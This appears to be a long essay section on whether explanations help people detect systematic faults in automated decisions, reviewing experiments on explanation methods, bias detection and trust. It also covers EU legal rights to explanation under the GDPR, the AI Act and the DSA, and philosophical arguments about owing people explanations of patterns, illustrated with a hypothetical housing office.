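Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept tests. That is right if rejection means a rating below 3. But some people may have noticed something without a warning, because those who had heat maps or concept tests gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, whereas people without explanations gave both models a median of 4. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so the real difference may be larger or smaller than a point. A hospital might also still use a faulty model that was rated 3.

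The warning did not help people who had no explanation. They even rated the faulty model above the sound one. To use a warning, people apparently also need a way to check the suspected signal, such as a concept test.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a program and reached a more hopeful conclusion. For each of three signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound model. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

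| Spurious signal | Heat maps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

With influential training examples as explanations, the classifier was right 86% of the time even for pictures that lacked the square and belonged to a category unrelated to it. The explanations therefore contained evidence of the fault, often in a form that Cardozo and colleagues think people can't perceive.

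This doesn't contradict the experiment with the dog breeds, in which people had to find the evidence themselves. Unlike an ordinary user, the classifier had also learned from many labelled explanations, and the faulty models that produced them relied on the same signal as those in the test. An organisation could train such a classifier for faults it can imagine and reproduce. The housing office could train one to detect a missing question about dependants, but anyone there who thought of that fault could check for it more easily by reading the script.

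### Why trust is a poor measure

Some researchers ask people whether an explanation increases their trust in a model or their sense that they understand it. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 doctors and nurses three kinds of single-decision explanation for a model that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. All three kinds raised both trust and reported understanding, and feature attributions raised them most. But the experiment didn't include a deliberately faulty model, so explanations that raise trust in good and bad models alike would score just as well on this measure.

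Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, included biased models. In a series of experiments, 818 people without machine learning expertise saw charts explaining individual loan decisions. They answered questions about what the model would decide, which factors had influenced it, whether any of those factors might be discriminatory and how much they trusted the model. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they were more likely to see the bias.

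Clearer chart designs, such as those that stated each factor's influence explicitly, slightly improved people's detection of bias, by 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person with the clearer chart would do better than a random person with the other chart about 56% of the time. The researchers could also increase trust by 0.19 standard deviations by making the bias less noticeable, even though the model was just as biased. A lender that judged its explanations by how much customers trusted them would therefore have a reason to choose a chart that made bias harder to notice.

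Trying to make explanations more sensible could have a similar effect. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses. Three medical experts reviewed its explanations, and engineers adjusted the explanation method until the experts agreed that the results matched medical knowledge. Junior doctors then chose doses more accurately with the system's help, while senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed. The engineers put the medical rules into the explanations, not into the model that chooses the doses. The adjustments make sense if strange explanations come from a poor explanation method, but if the model had learned something strange, they could hide it from the doctors.

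People who recognise a bias may still go along with it. Goyal (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people recognise the direct bias but not the indirect one, and in both cases they tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. For direct bias, measuring only recognition or only agreement would therefore have given a misleading picture of the explanations' effect.

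### Showing people errors in groups

People might notice a systematic fault more easily from a group of similar errors than from a single case. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this on 15 computer science students. The students looked at sets of up to 20 photographs in which a model had tried to detect objects such as trains, skis and broccoli. Two subgroup search programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, had picked some of the sets, and the others were random selections of the model's mistakes. For each set, a student described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly.

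The researchers then checked the descriptions on a wider sample of photographs, which earlier evaluations had mostly not done. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on photographs matching it was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy for that object.

| How the photographs were chosen | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
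| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant. The students also interpreted the same photographs differently. Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets the programs picked. For one of those sets, they all said the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different answers.

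A description could fit the photographs well and still be wrong. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the programs' sets. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains both by day and by night. A program that groups similar mistakes might show a student 20 missed trains, all photographed at night. "Trains at night" would describe them perfectly, but the model is no worse at night. To discover this, the student would also need to see the night trains that the model detected. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people check their guesses immediately and that search for counterexamples.

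Even the correct descriptions only identified where the model failed. "Broccoli on pizza" doesn't show whether the cheese causes the errors or the training data included too few pizzas. In the housing example, the equivalent would be "callers with dependants", which would help staff find the missing question but wouldn't identify it.

Once somebody has found a group of cases on which an AI does badly, telling users about it can help them act. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help and also saw the AI's accuracy on certain kinds of case that it handled badly. These cases made up 10 of the 30 that each person judged.

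The extra information could make people more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's mistakes in the groups where it performed poorly and relied on it more in the groups where it performed well. Their stated trust in the AI did not change significantly, which is another reason not to use trust as the measure. The benefit varied with how obvious the mistakes already were and whether people could correct them. For example, someone who learns that an AI often misidentifies a certain kind of bird may still not know which bird is in the picture.

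Cabrera and colleagues told participants the pattern, so the experiment did not test whether they could have found it themselves. The results suggest that a warning about a specific group is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A housing clerk who knew that the office often wrongly rejected callers with dependants could check those cases before anyone had traced the cause.

It is less clear whether global explanations, which describe a whole model, help in the same way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that adding them to local explanations improved understanding in some studies and kept people from trusting a model too much. In other studies it only gave people more to read. The benefits appeared mainly when people judged predictions from data, such as the risk that someone would reoffend, and could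 not easily check them. When a prediction depended on a text, people could check it by reading the text. These studies concern understanding, trust and performance, and there still seems to be no direct comparison of how well local and global explanations help people trace systematic faults.

### Users who compare their experiences

People without special tools sometimes find faults by trying things out together. In 2021, Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein named this "everyday algorithm auditing". A well-known case occurred on Twitter in 2020. The site automatically cropped large photographs to make previews, and users suspected that it favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted tall images with a face at each end to see which one the preview would show. Others swapped the positions, changed the backgrounds and tried the same thing with cartoon characters.

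Twitter tested the cropping model for bias before releasing it and found none. After the complaints, its researchers tested the model again. In 2021 they reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. The company moved away from automatic cropping.

The users noticed a problem and got the company to act, but they could not measure the bias reliably. In a hundred comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so a few striking examples could not have established a difference of this size. Most of the early complaints were about race, although the gap between men and women was larger. Researchers needed access to the model and a large set of photographs to establish both gaps.

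The Twitter test was unusually easy to repeat. Anyone could run it within minutes, change one thing at a time and share the result publicly. Claude's misrouted requests were harder to investigate this way, because one person's test could fail to reproduce another's bad answer. Sub-postmasters had no harmless way to experiment. Housing applicants would also struggle, because rejection letters are private and applying again with invented details could get them into trouble.

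Organisations can make such comparisons easier by collecting users' reports in one place. Cabrera and colleagues mention several systems, including Deblinder, that have used crowds to find unknown failures. People still need to compare these reports with cases in which nothing went wrong, for the same reason that the students needed to see the trains the model had detected.

### Telling people which channel they used

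No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people about their access channel helps them detect a fault. The closest is Goyal's experiment, in which some participants learned that the model was biased or that the proxy was correlated with the protected characteristic. When the bias was indirect, this information helped them recognise unfairness and make fairer decisions.

But those participants were told about the link. The experiments with unfamiliar signals suggest that many people would overlook a fact such as "you applied by telephone" if the letter didn't explain why it might matter. A sentence such as "we wrongly reject callers with children more often than website applicants with children" would probably be much more useful, but the office could write it only after finding the pattern.

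An experiment could compare different letters directly. Participants would imagine that they had two children, listen to a recording of the telephone interview and receive one of four versions of the rejection:

1. The income limit only.
2. The income limit and "dependants: 0".
3. The income limit and "you applied by telephone".
4. All three pieces of information.

The researchers would ask participants whether anything was wrong, what had caused it and what they would do next, and would score the three answers separately. Some participants should get a correct rejection, so the researchers can measure how often each letter leads people to suspect a fault that isn't there. If 20% of people named the missing question after reading one letter and 35% did after reading another, the experiment would need about 135 people per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

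The false zero would probably help participants more than the channel would, because a parent knows how many children she has but not what the office asks people who apply online. The channel might become more useful if participants could compare letters. A parent who was rejected after applying by telephone and another who was approved after applying on the website could see both the zero and the difference in how they applied. The experiment should therefore let some participants work in pairs.

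## Whether people are owed explanations of patterns

An organisation that has to explain an automated decision can describe how the system works in general or how it reached that decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, illustrate the difference with credit scoring. Before a lender scores an applicant, it can explain only how the system works, including which kinds of data it uses and how the score will affect the interest rate. Afterwards, it can also tell her what score she got and how much weight each piece of her data carried.

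The housing office could give the woman with two children both kinds of explanation without mentioning the fault. It could say that the income limit rises with the number of dependants, and that her income was above the limit for her recorded household. A thorough description of the system might add that the dependants field defaults to zero. She still wouldn't learn that the office wrongly rejects 42.5% of the qualifying callers who have dependants, because that fact concerns other people's applications. So whether she is owed an explanation of the pattern depends on whether she has a claim to know how the system treats others.

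### What people can demand under EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that seriously affect them and that a computer makes without human involvement. Wachter and colleagues concluded that this meant only information about how the system functions. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. Lawmakers seem to have deliberately left a right to one out of the binding text after including it in an earlier draft.

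The EU's Court of Justice has since read the article more generously, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm owed her a better explanation. More than five years later, the Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain.

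The court held that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. The firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the woman to understand which of her data it used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

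The housing office's letter nearly met that standard, since it gave the income at which the office would have approved her. But the court also pointed out that people have a separate right, under the opening words of Article 15(1), to see the data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct. If the housing office were in an EU country, the woman could use this right to obtain her record and find the false zero, so asking for her data would help her more than asking for the logic.

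In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a list of the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after the woman's. The list was meant to let her check the firm's account of her own score, but anyone with the list and some facts about the people on it could also look for groups that the firm scored unusually low. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to the list. If an explanation would include other people's data, the firm must show those data to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A regulator may therefore be able to see a pattern that the applicant can't.

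A company can't necessarily escape these duties by having someone else make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a newer right, which covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk AI system as well as fully automated ones. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. The central wording, quoted by Douglas (2025) in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, requires the organisation using the system to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the decision's main elements. An employer could satisfy this by telling a rejected applicant that software ranked her, that a manager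 relied on the ranking and that her short spells in earlier jobs counted against her. The employer would not have to tell her how other applicants fared.

Article 86 probably wouldn't help the housing applicant. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, but the office's program only compares an income with a limit that people have set. The fault lies in a telephone script and a default value, neither of which involves AI.

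It is slightly unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The Act as a whole was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July lawmakers amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. For systems used in areas such as employment and public services, both now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. The right therefore appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

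### Informed self-advocacy

People can have a moral claim to information even when they have no legal right to it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh bases such a claim on people's need for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this, because nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. She thinks self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, and that such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate without it.

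She argues that evidence of unfairness is often not enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, realised that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not have known what to make of the same evidence. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant.

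Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules and the reasons for them, and to provide what she calls population-level causal explanations. These tell a loan applicant what generally causes people to repay loans, so that she can become a better borrower. They differ from explanations of patterns in outputs because they leave out what causes the lender's decisions. A lender could provide them in full while its app kept cutting off flat numbers.

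She also proposes that people have access to free experts, much as people claiming benefits have had caseworkers, because few have the time or knowledge to deal with every institution that affects them. An expert who sees many cases can notice patterns of mistakes and unfairness that no client could see alone, and can explain them to the people affected. In Stanford HAI's 2020 interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*, she imagines everyone having a representative to ask about confusing decisions.

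Vredenburgh's critics can object that a summary of a complicated model will be either too complicated to use or too simple to be true. A misleading summary is worse than none if people rely on it. She accepts that this will sometimes happen. Where a system imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid models that nobody can explain well enough for people to follow the rules. Where it distributes benefits such as jobs, she would allow vaguer explanations as long as all applicants are equally well informed.

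The objection is weaker against the expert's work on patterns, because she can compare decisions without summarising the model. But she sees only the people who come to her. If every client is a rejected caller, she can't tell whether website applicants do better, so she needs the office's records as well as her clients' letters.

According to Vredenburgh, US discrimination law already requires employers with suspicious hiring patterns to justify their methods. Regulators look for groups that an employer hires at less than about 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If we apply the same test to the housing office's approvals of qualifying applicants, the invented figures show how much the result depends on the choice of groups.

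| Comparison | Approval rates | Ratio | Below 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and website | 80% and 95% | 84% | No |
| Over 65 and 65 or under | 87.5% and 93.1% | 94% | No |
| Telephone and website, applicants with dependants | 57.5% and 95% | 61% | Yes |

Discrimination law does not protect telephone applicants as a group, so the office would have no duty to explain even the last result. The law might protect the older applicants, but the difference in their approval rate is too small to trigger the test.

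### Autonomy

Vaassen gives a different reason for wanting explanations, one that would apply even if an algorithm made no mistakes. In his GOV-1 example, applicants for government jobs can have another system check their results and can hold the government responsible for errors. But a student still can't weigh a government job against starting a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what it would take to get the job. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for failing to reach a goal if nobody would tell them how to reach it.

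This argument supports telling people about some patterns. The links that Vaassen wants people to know about hold across many applicants, so nobody can establish them from one decision. A parent deciding how to apply for help with rent would also want to know that applying by telephone is risky. Vaassen points out that an outside audit could uncover bias without telling applicants how to get a different result, so a confidential audit wouldn't protect their autonomy.

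However, the argument applies only while the information is useful for planning. Once the office has corrected the script, future callers don't need to know that it was wrong. The parents it rejected last year do need to know, but their claim is based on having lost money they were entitled to, which is closer to Vredenburgh's concern with correcting mistakes.

The most serious difficulty for Vaassen is that people get by without knowing how most decisions are made. A student who applies to fifty private employers doesn't know how each of them chooses, but she can still plan a career because a skill one employer ignores may impress another. GOV-1 threatens her autonomy partly because it controls every government job. Vredenburgh similarly argues that personal explanations of credit decisions matter less if lenders use a variety of scoring models. This objection holds only if decision-makers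 actually use different methods. When many employers buy similar personality tests, an applicant like Behm can face the same obstacle at all of them, and only someone who compares his rejections is likely to notice.

### Judging results instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shares many of these aims but doubts that explanations can achieve them. For example, a bank might turn down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. Knowing this reason is enough if she only wants to improve her chances, but to judge whether the bank is fair, she needs to know why the history matters. A long history may be a sign of careful borrowing, or it may just be more common among wealthy people.

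Taylor sees three problems with a right to explanations of this kind. The factors that made a difference may be impossible to identify in a very complex model. An algorithm has no reasons of its own, so asking for them may make as little sense as asking a cloud why it rained. And if people were entitled to the reasons of the organisations that use algorithms, whole industries would have to open their decisions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She doesn't think the last problem is decisive, but it means supporters of such a right need a very strong case.

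Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their results. In 2020, many British pupils received calculated grades instead of sitting exams, and the calculation lowered the grades of pupils at schools that had done badly in the past. In her view, people could object to that result without first establishing what the designers intended, because a system that consistently favours the rich gives them reason enough to act.

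This would make patterns more important, since a consistent result is a pattern. But people can know that a result is bad without knowing how to change it. The charity for older people judged the housing office by its results and correctly found that over-65s did worse, but it would then have rewritten the pension rules, which had nothing to do with the problem. Taylor herself admits that it is unclear how well a focus on results would protect people's autonomy or the other goods that explanations are supposed to provide.

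Her objections are also weaker against explanations of patterns than against explanations of single decisions. The housing auditor changed the script, resubmitted the applications and counted the rejections, without relying on the program to explain its decisions. She could have done the same if the program had been a huge neural network. When the cause lies inside such a network, changing the inputs can still show what the outputs respond to, though perhaps not why.

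### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a right to most kinds of explanation, including higher-level explanations of an entire system. They argue that each version of the right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what people really want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

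The argument is strong where an organisation can fix the problem by itself. If the bank discovers that the station's ticket machines send a foreign code, it can have the setting corrected so that travellers can buy their tickets. The bank owes it to them to look for the fault and remove it. They may be curious about what went wrong, but they lose little if nobody tells them.

The housing office, by contrast, can't work out which rejections to reverse, because its records show zero dependants for every caller. It has to write to all the callers it rejected, both the 400 it rejected wrongly and those it rejected rightly, tell them that the clerks never asked about dependants, and invite them to reply. Correcting the records of those who report dependants would lead to 300 approvals. The office needs to explain the fault because only the callers have the missing information, and they won't know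 to provide it otherwise.

The 300 cases also have a single cause. Karlan and Kugelberg's point about rarity has less force when one explanation can correct hundreds of decisions. Their rejection of whole-system explanations doesn't settle whether people are owed explanations of patterns, because an account of how a system works in general may leave out the factor behind a particular pattern. Still, their argument suggests that the more basic duty is to look for faults and repair them. People seem to have the strongest claim to hear about a pattern when they need the information to get a decision reversed, avoid further harm or seek compensation.

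### Letting other people compare the explanations

A right that individuals must exercise one at a time is an inefficient way to find a pattern. The Austrian woman went to a regulator and then through proceedings in several courts over a €10 contract. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information gives people the illusion of a remedy. They note that individual privacy rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, and they want greater use of impact assessments and agencies that act for users. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, observes that the debate has focused on the people subject to a decision, which some scholars have criticised.

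*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote provider cannot verify that it is true.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the rule the platform applied and whether it used automated tools. Platforms other than small ones must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Researchers can use the database to count how often each platform removes particular kinds of content and how often it does so automatically, which users can't learn from the statement about their own post.

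In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed about 353 million statements, submitted by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU over the first 100 days. They found large differences in how the platforms moderated content, which no single statement could have revealed. They also compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X (formerly Twitter). Some differences between platforms could therefore come from how they filled in the forms.

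More seriously, the database records only what platforms restricted, not what they allowed. If it contained 900 removals of posts about one subject and 300 about another, the platform might be three times as strict about the first subject, or people might post about it three times as often. A public file of the housing office's wrong rejections would have the same defect, since it would contain 400 from each channel and none of the office's other decisions.

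The Digital Services Act partly makes up for this by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern serious risks to society, and a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A researcher with this access might be able to compare removed posts with similar posts that stayed up. But researchers can't use the Act to request data from hospitals, banks or housing offices.

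### Explaining why a system is fit for use

*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes that the makers of medical AI give doctors an institutional explanation, which would cover how they designed and tested the system, whom they consulted, which settings it works in and how they will monitor it. The paper draws an analogy with a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust the training and supervision behind it. A heat map or an accuracy score likewise means little to a doctor with no reason to trust the model's makers.

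A good institutional explanation includes patterns that the system's makers already know about. For instance, a doctor who learns that a skin cancer system was trained mostly on light-skinned people will expect it to be less reliable for patients with darker skin. She can act on this before the system misdiagnoses anybody, without needing an explanation of each diagnosis.

But makers can't warn people about conditions they never tested. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred photographs. In practice, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system was much less effective on them or couldn't read them at all. Theunissen and Browning blame this on the gap between the system's designers and the nurses who had to use it. They want designers to work with users from the start and to keep auditing the system once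 it is in use.

An institution also has an interest in presenting its system as reliable, as the Post Office did with Horizon. Its explanations would be more convincing if they included results that outsiders could check. The housing office could publish its error rates for applicants with and without dependants in each application channel, and describe how it measured them. Applicants could benefit without reading the figures themselves, because a charity or journalist could do it for them.

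### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Publishing such rates could expose individuals if the groups are small. If only one family with five children telephoned the office last year, anyone who knows the family can work out its result from the group's error rate. An office can avoid this by publishing rates only for groups above a certain size, but then it hides faults that affect smaller groups.

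Privacy protections can also make the pattern harder to find. Checking whether a system makes more mistakes about disabled people requires knowing who is disabled, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. According to FPF, the Digital Omnibus now lets organisations process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system, whereas the earlier provision covered only high-risk systems. The new provision explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

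Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling the Austrian woman more. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't impose such a blanket exclusion. A regulator or court has to see the disputed information and weigh the interests in each case. This protects applicants in principle, but Vaassen warns that people could lose their right in practice if they must first show, for every request, that an answer would reveal no secrets. Explanations of patterns will often raise fewer problems with trade secrets, since the housing office, for example, can tell people that its script left out a question without disclosing any code.

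Gaming is a more serious worry for some systems. A thief who knew the bank's simple fraud model could use a stolen card abroad all day as long as each purchase cost less than £50. The bank therefore has a good reason to show its rules to a regulator but not to the public.

That reason doesn't apply to most faults. An applicant who switches to the website because the telephone script is defective gets the result she should have had already. The reason does apply to faults that work in people's favour. If the telephone field had defaulted to four dependants, every caller would have had an income limit of at least £2,700, and announcing this would have attracted callers who didn't qualify. In that case the office should correct the script first and explain afterwards.
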